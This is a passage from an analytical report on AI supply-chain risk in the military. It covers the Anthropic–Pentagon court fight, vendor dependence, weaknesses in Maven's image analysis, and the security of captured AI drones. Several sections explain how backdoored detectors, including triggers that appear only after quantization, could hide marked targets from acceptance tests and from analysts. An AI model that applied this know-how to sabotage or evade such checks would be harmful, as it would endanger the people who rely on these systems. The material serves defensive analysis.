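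Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He said that in a separate incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The Pentagon also argued that declining to buy Claude would not remove the risk, because other contractors could bring Anthropic in as a subcontractor.

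Anthropic replied that it had hidden nothing. Its restrictions were in the contract, and the Pentagon had accepted them for about two years. The company said it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or shut down a model it had delivered. Each new version is a separate model that the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael described, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. On this view, a company that refuses to sell a product for two purposes is exercising an ordinary commercial right, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

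Research on backdoors supports part of the government's argument. A skilled and dishonest trainer could sabotage an update in a way that acceptance tests would miss, so testing each version does not fully protect the Pentagon. The same is true of updates from OpenAI, Google and every other vendor. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors, and the two courts disagreed about whether distrust was a lawful reason.

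### The ruling in California

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. On 27 August 2026, the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin held that the older statute concerns covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement over a contract. She wrote that a technology company does not become "a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms.

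The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract.

Lin doubted that the stated reasons were the real ones. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. On 17 March he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and discussed only the danger of future updates. In April the government began discussing the use of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. Lin found these facts inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage and concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them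 in public, in violation of the First Amendment. Lin also found that the government had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another vendor by ordinary means.

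### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In the case under the newer statute, by contrast, three judges refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. In June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

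On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk the statute covers. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company disapproves of. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended". Under this reasoning, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy or had acted in secret.

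Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest them. On free speech, he found that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, where Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

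### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the meaning of supply chain risk, because they interpreted different words. The government made this point in early September, when it told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin and Katsas considered the same negotiations and the same week of announcements, but Lin found retaliation for speech and Katsas found a disagreement over a contract.

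Katsas and Lin also emphasised different facts about the product. Katsas relied on limits trained into the model, while Lin stressed that the two disputed bans existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A user can break a contract term and face a lawsuit later, but doesn't get the requested output when a model refuses. Lin's order describes one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

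Critics of the September ruling say it stretches the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision, while Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. This concern is reasonable, since commercial vendors generally train their models to refuse some requests, and a later defence secretary could object to different refusals. To exclude a vendor, an agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the Anthropic decision suggests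 that judges may defer heavily to such a finding.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials supported the request, as did several Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The designation under the newer statute stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court decides otherwise, and Anthropic's victory in California does not remove it.

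### Moving off Claude

On 5 March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. On 10 September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the last of the classified work, about a tenth, would move off Anthropic's products by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the intelligence system, had moved months earlier.

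So a department in a hurry, acting on the president's orders, still needed more than six months. This is only a rough measure of the difficulty, because the March order in California lifted some of the legal pressure and officials may simply have used the time they had. But several things do slow such a change. The cloud companies and the Pentagon have to test and approve each replacement. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and their trade associations told the California court that some had to re-engineer what they sell to the Pentagon. Staff presumably also had to rewrite prompts and tools tuned to Claude's habits. The Pentagon has not published what any of this cost.

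It is also unclear how good the replacements are. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had strong reason to call the change a success. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that nobody could yet tell whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But two of the reports they cite as evidence of the military's difficulties date from March, soon after the change began.

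The official who complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil also said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal's missing features for the difference, not its models.

The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic only because other companies sold models of roughly similar ability. A buyer that fell out with TSMC would find it much harder to switch, since few factories can make the most advanced accelerators.

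Anthropic told the California court that, with the full designation in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. Other suppliers will probably take this into account when they negotiate terms, and some may accept contracts they dislike or decide not to sell to the military.

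### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

A supplier has more power when the product runs on its own machines, as Israel's military intelligence found in 2025. That August, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including work on cybersecurity.

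Microsoft and Anthropic both objected to mass surveillance and relied on their terms of use. But Microsoft stopped a service that was in use, while Anthropic refused to change the terms of a future contract and, on the undisputed evidence in California, had no way to switch off a model already on a classified network. The Israeli unit had some warning, and The Guardian reported that it moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article. A customer can copy stored recordings to another cloud fairly easily if it has somewhere to put them, but it can't copy a model whose weights it never held.

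Google could not suddenly switch off NATO's air-gapped cloud in this way. But NATO still needs Google for updates, so if Google withdrew, the system would gradually become outdated and less secure.

Companies also withdraw for reasons largely unrelated to the customer's recent conduct, such as objections from their own staff. In 2018 Google left Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. A supplier's employees are therefore part of the supply chain, and a contract with the company does not prevent them from objecting. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the firms now replacing Anthropic, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

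### One model or several

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the best available. He argued that the department should have several vendors because the leading one changes every month or even every week. His argument is mainly about a supplier failing, but it also applies to a supplier restricting use. If one vendor refuses a task or changes its terms, the Pentagon can turn to another, and a vendor with competitors has less power in negotiations.

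Buying several models gives less protection when they share other parts of the supply chain:

- Users of Maven reach the different models through a single platform. Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development, as Toh and Mullins point out. Replacing Claude inside Maven left the dependence on Palantir as it was.
- Two vendors may rent space in the same cloud. An outage there, or a dispute with the cloud company, would stop both models.
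- If two models run on the same type of accelerator, a flaw such as the one behind the GPUThor attack affects both, and so does a shortage.
- Vendors collect much of their training text from the same public web. An attacker who plants a few hundred poisoned documents there may reach more than one model.

The contracts also share a requirement that vendors accept "any lawful use", so a company that objects to a particular use is likely to leave altogether, and several might leave over the same event.

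Each additional vendor also adds work, because it brings its own software into the classified network, its own maintenance staff and its own weights to guard. A second model is a substitute only if staff have already tested it on the task and connected it to the data it needs. Otherwise the Pentagon would have to start another migration like the one from Claude, perhaps during a war.

Toh and Mullins recommend that the government rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems, especially the data that models learn from and process. They accept that this would cost more at first, and they don't propose that the government stop buying commercial products. Their emphasis on data makes sense because if the Pentagon controls its data and the connections to it, it can replace a model without replacing everything around it.

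Open models offer another way to reduce a supplier's power. Once the Pentagon has downloaded the weights of a model from a company such as Reflection, the company can't take them back, and the department can train the model further to change what it refuses. The choice of models is limited because some of the best open ones are Chinese, and US rules keep models such as DeepSeek out of Pentagon systems. The military would also have to maintain an open model itself or pay someone else to, and it would still depend on the developer or a competitor to train a better one.

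## Weaknesses in AI for reconnaissance

Maven, the system from which the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026, began in 2017 as a project to process more drone video than people could watch. The name now covers several things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and makes maps for the US government, develops vision models under the name NGA Maven. Palantir's software platform, the Maven Smart System, displays the models' results on a map with data from many other sources.

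Armed forces use AI to analyze reconnaissance images because they collect far more than people can examine. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), spoke of "millions of detects" a day (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

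### From an image to a target

A satellite image can cover a whole city, so software usually cuts it into small tiles. A vision model searches each tile for the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and gives each possible object a position, a label and a confidence score. Those that score above a chosen threshold become detections. In live video, the user sees each detection inside a yellow box.

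The platform combines detections with other information, such as radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. CSIS reports that the installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can turn a detection into a target with a few clicks, compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time, and pass on a strike request. In the army exercises that shaped the platform, the chain of command then approved the request, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. The platform's language model can read thousands of detections and look for patterns over time.

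### Who owns it, who hosts it and who uses it

*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps message calls the Maven Smart System government-owned and contractor-operated. That seems to conflict with Palantir's ownership of the platform, which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has called the company's "software-as-a-service product". Both descriptions can be true if the government owns the data and its own installation while Palantir owns the underlying software.

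The platform runs on commercial cloud infrastructure in unclassified, secret and top secret versions. NGA is the largest user of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators in Amazon's classified cloud, according to Whitworth, so at least some of its vision models probably run there. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave the office of its research and engineering chief until the end of September to take over from NGA in authorising the platform and its cloud. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) suspected that the hurry had left security flaws, but did not identify any.

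Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Stanley said it helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That figure shows how heavily the military relied on the system but doesn't measure its accuracy. In October the Marine Corps told its commands to give accounts to authorised staff at every level.

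### Where an attacker could interfere

An attacker who controls part of this system could hide a target, invent one, or learn what the analysts are looking for.

| Compromised part | Hiding a target | Inventing a target | Revealing analysts' interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Delete or alter a tile | Paste an object into a tile | Copy the list of photographed sites |
| Vision model or its accelerator | Ignore objects that carry a mark | Report an object that isn't there | Learn from stolen weights which objects the model recognises |
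| Map platform | Filter out a detection, whichever sensor made it | Add a false entry | Copy searches and target lists |
| Collection planning | Point satellites and drones elsewhere | Exaggerate the importance of an empty site | Learn where they will look next |

Researchers have built backdoors that cause both false negatives and false positives in object detectors. *BadDet+* (2026) describes attacks that make a detector miss or mislabel marked objects. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) also describes attacks that make the detector report objects that don't exist, and its triggers are invisible to people.

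An attacker normally has to get data out of a classified network to learn what analysts are looking for, but suppliers also hold some of this information. In July 2025 Maxar (2025) announced a contract to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars for NGA at many specified locations. Maxar has to know the locations to do the work, so a spy inside the company might learn where NGA is looking without getting into an NGA network. Collection planning will also become a more attractive target. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that NGA wants AI to continuously suggest options for its satellites. An enemy who could read those suggestions would know when to move a launcher.

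### Fooling a detector that nobody has sabotaged

An enemy with no access to the system can still try to deceive it from the ground. One method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to cause detection errors. Patches work very well when researchers paste them into digital images, but much less consistently outdoors.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested patches designed to fool four versions of a common detector. They measured mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. When added to images digitally, their larger patch cut a car detector's score from 45% to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 27%. They then printed patches on squares of paper about 1.2 metres wide, fixed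 one to the roof of a Jeep in the California desert and filmed it from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

The most likely reason is scale. A patch designed for satellite images would have been 48 metres wide at its original scale, about 40 times the width of the paper. Even in a purely digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect. The team concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated", though they had trained their models with limited resources and designed most of their patches without allowing for changes in size.

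Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report more success. Their patches accounted for changes in scale, angle and light, and the cameras were closer, at about 40 and 60 metres. The table gives their main results for YOLOv3, an older detector.

| Position of the patch | Digital score (56% with no patch) | Digital score with a random pattern | Outdoor confidence, as a share of normal |
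|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6% | 20% | 20% to 75% |
| Around the car | 7% | 27% | 43% to 75% |

The outdoor figures are average confidence scores, not the share of cars missed. If a detector normally gives a car a confidence score of 90%, a roof patch would reduce it to between 18% and 67%. With a threshold of 50%, the detector would miss the car at 18% but still report it at 67%. In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof produced much of the effect, presumably because it covered part of the car. The outdoor results include no random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the fall in confidence came from the calculated design.

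Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker had the model's weights, and they used only three cars. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), which introduced patches placed around a car, found that the effect depends on light, weather, season and distance. So an enemy who has stolen the model might well hide some vehicles from a low drone, but would struggle to know which ones were hidden on a given day.

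Patches look less promising against satellites. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, as in one of the desert team's datasets, a roof patch 1.2 metres wide fills only about four by four pixels. A missile launcher has room for a larger pattern, but nobody in these experiments tested one.

Armies can already cause false detections with cheap decoys and missed detections with camouflage, as Hartnett and colleagues point out, so a patch is worth the trouble only if it works better. Neither their paper nor Woo and Lee's compares patches with these methods. An inflatable launcher or a good camouflage net can also fool a person, but an analyst who looks at the image will probably still see a vehicle with a patch on it.

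### A hundred launchers in a million tiles

A backdoor gives an attacker more control than an adversarial patch does, because the attacker can train the model to respond to a chosen mark at many sizes and angles.

Suppose a million tiles contain 100 missile launchers, each in a separate tile. The detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 empty tiles. It reports 95 real launchers and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one detection in 12 is real.

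Suppose a detector normally finds 95% of missile launchers, but a backdoor makes it ignore any launcher with a certain painted mark. If the enemy paints that mark on 20 of its 100 launchers, the detector misses those 20 and still finds 95% of the other 80, which is 76.

| | Sound model | Model with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 95 | 76 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 24 |
| False detections | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
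| Share of launchers found | 95% | 76% |
| Share of all tiles classified correctly | 99.8995% | 99.8976% |

The detector now misses almost five times as many launchers, but its overall accuracy has dropped by only about 0.002 percentage points. Accuracy is a poor measure when nearly every tile is empty. A detector that never reported anything would score 99.99%, which is better than either model in the table.

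The number of detections wouldn't reveal the sabotage either. The total falls by 19, from about 1,095 to 1,076, but if false detections occur independently of each other, their number typically varies by about 30 from one set of a million tiles to the next. The share of launchers found falls sharply, but an analyst can calculate it only by knowing where all 100 are. The buyer knows this in an acceptance test, but none of the test launchers would carry the mark.

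The example assumes that the trigger always works, which may overstate the attack's success. According to *BadDet+*, earlier attacks on detectors sometimes failed even when researchers poisoned a much larger share of the training data. Some backdoored models also detected the same object twice, once with the false label and once with the true one. If the trigger worked on only 15 of the 20 marked launchers, the detector would find about 81 launchers instead of 76. Like a patch, a painted mark also has to work despite distance, dust and bad light.

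### Whether analysts and other sensors would notice

The usual reply is that nobody relies on a single model. A backdoor in an optical model doesn't affect radar or intercepted radio signals, and trained people review the AI's output. According to ExecutiveGov, Whitworth has acknowledged that a threat identified by AI needs some corroboration before anyone briefs a commander or the president.

Analysts have also rejected bad output. Special operators who received an early version of Maven found it useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare, which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The models later helped at times, and once detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of their detections were wrong, an error rate that gives users good reason to check each one.

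This is a good defence against invented targets, because a false detection prompts someone to look at the image. In the launcher example, analysts already have to reject about 1,000 false detections, so an attacker may gain little for the effort of adding a few more. An invented target is more dangerous if the attacker also alters the image or puts a decoy at the same spot.

Reviewing detections helps much less with hidden targets, because a missed launcher produces no detection to review. Whitworth said army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate a unit could review the 1,095 detections in a little over an hour, but the remaining tiles would take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks without a break. An analyst who checked a random sample of 10,000 of those tiles would have only about a 21% chance of coming across even one of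 the 24 missed launchers.

The pace also limits how carefully people can check what the model does report. In exercises, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, parts of Palantir's software can automate the process until a person only approves the target. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet.

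There is little public evidence on what analysts do with those seconds. NGA says it has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection", but gives no error rates, and the comparison with 2,000 people measures staffing and speed. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) of the American broadcaster NPR that people had assured her errors could be kept in check "rather well", and that this needed continual testing. The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated NGA's integration of Maven, but the report is classified and its one recommendation remains open, according to the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many errors analysts catch, though this doesn't show that analysts accept Maven's output uncritically.

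Stanley said human searchers also missed things because they got tired and distracted watching screens for 16 hours a day, which was a reason for starting Maven. A sabotaged model that finds 76 launchers may still find far more than a tired crew would, but the launchers it misses are ones the enemy has chosen to hide, whereas tired people miss them more or less at random.

Other sensors protect better against hidden targets, as long as they search independently. Suppose a radar satellite would find 12 of the 20 marked launchers if it scanned the whole area. If operators point it only at places where the optical model has reported something, it may find none of them. NGA uses AI to tip off other systems and the people who plan collection, so some of its sensors depend on earlier detections. This saves scarce satellite time, but it can make the next sensor miss the same targets the model missed.

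Agreement between systems can also be misleading. NGA feeds Maven's detections into several other platforms, so two officers may see the same launcher on different systems when both are showing a single detection by one model. Allies may not provide an independent check either. NATO also bought its version of the Smart System from Palantir, in a six-month process with no competing supplier (Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). It is not clear from that account whether NATO's version uses the same vision models.

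An armed force could use independent sensors to test the model in service. Suppose radar finds 50 launchers without help from Maven, and the enemy has marked one in five, as in the example. A sound model should have reported about 48, but the sabotaged one would have reported about 38. Analysts who looked at the 12 missing launchers would probably see that most carried the same mark. The comparison requires records from a sensor that Maven didn't direct and a platform that keeps each source separate. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Putting everything on one map makes it easier to compare sources, but it leaves fewer other systems to check the map platform against if someone has compromised it.

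## Drones and other autonomous systems that can be captured

An analyst who uses Maven can reject a false detection before anyone fires, but a drone that selects its own target depends entirely on its manufactured components. Wyatt (2023), in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that without a human operator, no one is there to spot a badly adjusted sight or a civilian aircraft mistaken for a target.

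The drone also carries those components, and the model, to places where the enemy can collect them. In the Kherson region, Ukrainian jamming brought down a Russian drone with automatic final guidance before it locked on to its target, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*. The commander of the Ukrainian unit then analysed the drone in a video. Other drones hit the ground without exploding.

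An enemy needs only one intact copy of a model. If 1% of a force's drones land intact in enemy hands, the chance that the enemy has at least one after *n* flights is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 flights. Russia alone made around two million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Pilots fly FPV drones through video goggles, and most of these drones do not choose their own targets, but a force that flies drones carrying a model at anything like that scale should assume that the enemy has the model.

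Jamming also makes it hard to check or correct a model in the field. Even where a satellite link works, using it can be dangerous, because an enemy can locate a transmitter without reading its messages. In *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, a white paper published by Latent AI, a company that adapts models for small devices, Tzoumas (2026) quotes Chris Ritter of Dell Technologies: "The transmission itself becomes a location." Tzoumas also warns that accuracy can decline unnoticed as conditions diverge from the training data, because the model keeps reporting high confidence. These problems matter most for systems that serve for months. A one-way attack drone never needs an update in flight, because its makers can put the new model in the next batch.

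### What a captured drone can reveal

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found NVIDIA Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, inside such drones. An operator apparently programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone selects the exact target, such as a propane tank.

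Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted. Investigators could view the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course, and could tell from its code what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. This is the clearest public example of what an enemy can learn from a lost drone. The account rests mainly on Ukrainian sources, though the Times reporters photographed the modules in two similar wrecks.

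| On the board | What the enemy learns | How it could help against other drones |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | How the model responds to any image | Test camouflage and decoys on a private copy |
| Target classes | What the drone attacks and what it ignores | Hide or disguise the right objects first |
| Terrain images and mission plan | Where the drones are likely to fly | Place guns and jammers along the route |
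| Keys shared across the fleet | How to read or imitate the fleet's messages | Send false commands until every drone has new keys |
| Guidance software | How the drone navigates and attacks | Copy it or look for bugs |

An enemy that captures a model can also run photographs through it to find conditions that its makers neglected in training, such as snow or vehicles half hidden under trees.

Woo and Lee assumed that their attacker had the detector's weights, and the patches they calculated still gave uneven results outdoors. Soldiers who capture a drone can take a simpler approach by photographing their own vehicles under different nets, running the pictures through the captured model and keeping whichever net prevents detection. Every drone with the same weights would probably make the same mistake. This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share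 a flawed part. Nobody has publicly shown that either side in Ukraine has tested camouflage this way on a captured model.

Russia's V2U drone may have a weakness that takes even less analysis to exploit. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2U lacks the communication parts an operator would need, and that V2Us appear to use visual markings to coordinate in groups. Anyone who recovers a V2U can see the markings. Copying them might confuse other drones in the group, though there is no report that Ukraine has tried this.

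An enemy that captures a drone cannot always make a working copy of it. Euromaidan Press reported in May 2026 that Russia had reverse-engineered the hardware of the Hornet, an American-Ukrainian attack drone, but had not gained its advantage, which lies in proprietary software. Hornets have flown over the edges of occupied Mariupol, more than 100 kilometres from Ukrainian positions, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Ukrainian troops are unlikely to be able to retrieve a Hornet that comes down there, so whatever protects its software has to work without their help.

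An enemy may sometimes be able to study a military drone's AI without capturing the drone. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone made by ZALA Aero, described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA Aero advertises for civilian drones that inspect power lines and find fires. If the two programs are largely the same, someone who bought the civilian product could study much of the military one.

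### Protecting a drone that may be lost

Anti-tamper design is meant to stop whoever captures a device from reading or altering it, or to destroy its secrets before they can. The obvious first step is to encrypt the stored weights, which would have made the work in Zaporizhzhia much harder. But the board has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the drone needs the key during flight. If the key is stored permanently on the board, a good laboratory may eventually extract it.

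The crew can load the key that decrypts the model's weights into working memory just before launch, so that it disappears when the power goes off. A wreck with a dead battery then holds only encrypted weights. But a brief power failure in flight also erases the key, and the drone loses its model. A drone that lands with its battery connected may still hold the key.

Designers can also make the drone erase its keys when it is lost, but the drone needs some way to recognise that:

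- Erasing after a long silence from the operator lets the enemy destroy the key by jamming the link.
- Erasing after a hard landing may ruin a reconnaissance drone that its own side could have reused.
- Erasing when a timer runs out is simple and suits one-way drones, whose flight time the crew knows in advance. It leaves the key in place if the drone crashes early.

Suppose the enemy recovers 10 drones intact over 1,000 missions. If the erasure system triggers by mistake on 2% of missions, it spoils about 20 flights to protect 10 boards. If it works on 90% of captured drones, the chance that it protects all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the enemy has about a 65% chance of getting a readable copy of the shared weights.

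Giving each drone separate keys limits what an adversary gains from capturing one, but giving each a separate model would be far more expensive, since every version needs training and testing. It is cheaper to load each drone with only the terrain images for its route, and with no model trained on imagery that would do serious harm if it leaked.

Methods reported from the war are cruder. In *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access*, Khomenko cites a Telegram channel about bomb disposal, which reported that Russian forces have wired explosives to the Starlink satellite terminals on some Molniya drones. Ukrainian engineers evidently found the explosives, though such a trap may deter a less careful finder. It also endangers civilians and the force's own soldiers.

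Ukraine has reportedly put malware in some of its drones that can burn out the USB port, block new software or reveal the location of anyone who reuses the drone. The evidence, reported by Euromaidan Press citing *Forbes*, is weak because it comes from a video shared on social media, though the technique is feasible. Such malware could slow a soldier who wants to fly the drone again, but a laboratory could probably avoid it by removing the storage chip and reading it separately.

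### When the tested model is not the one that flies

The file on the board may be encrypted and validly signed and still not be the model that testers approved. To fit a model on a small board, engineers may fine-tune it, change its structure, convert it with a compiler and quantize its weights. Tzoumas says the result is in effect no longer the same model, although it still does the same task. The white paper gives no measurements of how much the behaviour changes, and Latent AI sells this kind of work, but it is easy to see how these steps could change the behaviour.

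An 8-bit number can take 256 values. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. Most of these errors cancel out, but not all. A truck that scored 51% in the original model might score 49% in the compressed one, and a drone with a 50% threshold would no longer report it.

An overall accuracy figure can conceal such changes. Suppose the original and compressed models each find 950 of 1,000 trucks in the test set, but the compressed model misses 20 that the original found and finds 20 that the original missed. Both score 95%. If most of the newly missed trucks were photographed at dusk, the compressed model is worse for a mission at dusk, and only an image-by-image comparison would reveal it.

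Compressing a model can also activate sabotage. Sanghyun Hong and colleagues showed in 2021 that a trainer can make a model's harmful behaviour appear only after quantization. A buyer who scans only the original full-precision file for backdoors would examine a version that behaves harmlessly.

Proper retesting therefore begins after the last change:

1. Engineers freeze the final file, sign it, and record which compiler and settings produced it.
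2. They repeat the acceptance tests on the same type of board that the drone carries, because different chips can round differently. The tests should include a hot board and a low battery, which can slow the model down.
3. They compare its answers with the original model's, image by image, and look for a pattern in the differences.
4. They search the compressed model for backdoors. This is harder than searching the original, because trigger inversion usually follows small, smooth changes in the output, and rounding turns these into steps.
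5. They repeat the process whenever someone changes the model, the compiler or the board.

The 3,000 tests described earlier, which put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, apply only to the file that passed them. A force with three types of board and a monthly update would have to test 36 files a year. Tzoumas reports that guidance issued in May 2025 by the National Security Agency and two other US agencies also calls for verification each time new data or feedback enters a model, with the same rigour as for the original training.

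Armies at war have strong reasons to retrain and test models quickly. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, has developed Mushtra-E, which retrains vision models on a user's own recent footage and has a version for units in the field. According to CSIS, it automates everything from collecting data to deploying the new model, and accepts only data from the user's own aircraft. That restriction makes it harder to poison the training data, though an enemy can still stage what those aircraft film. Retraining may keep the model useful as the enemy changes its camouflage, but someone has to decide how much testing to skip. A few hours of tests on recent footage may be defensible for a cheap drone sent against vehicles on an empty front-line road, but would be much harder to defend for a drone that selects targets in a city.

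### Foreign modules in recovered weapons

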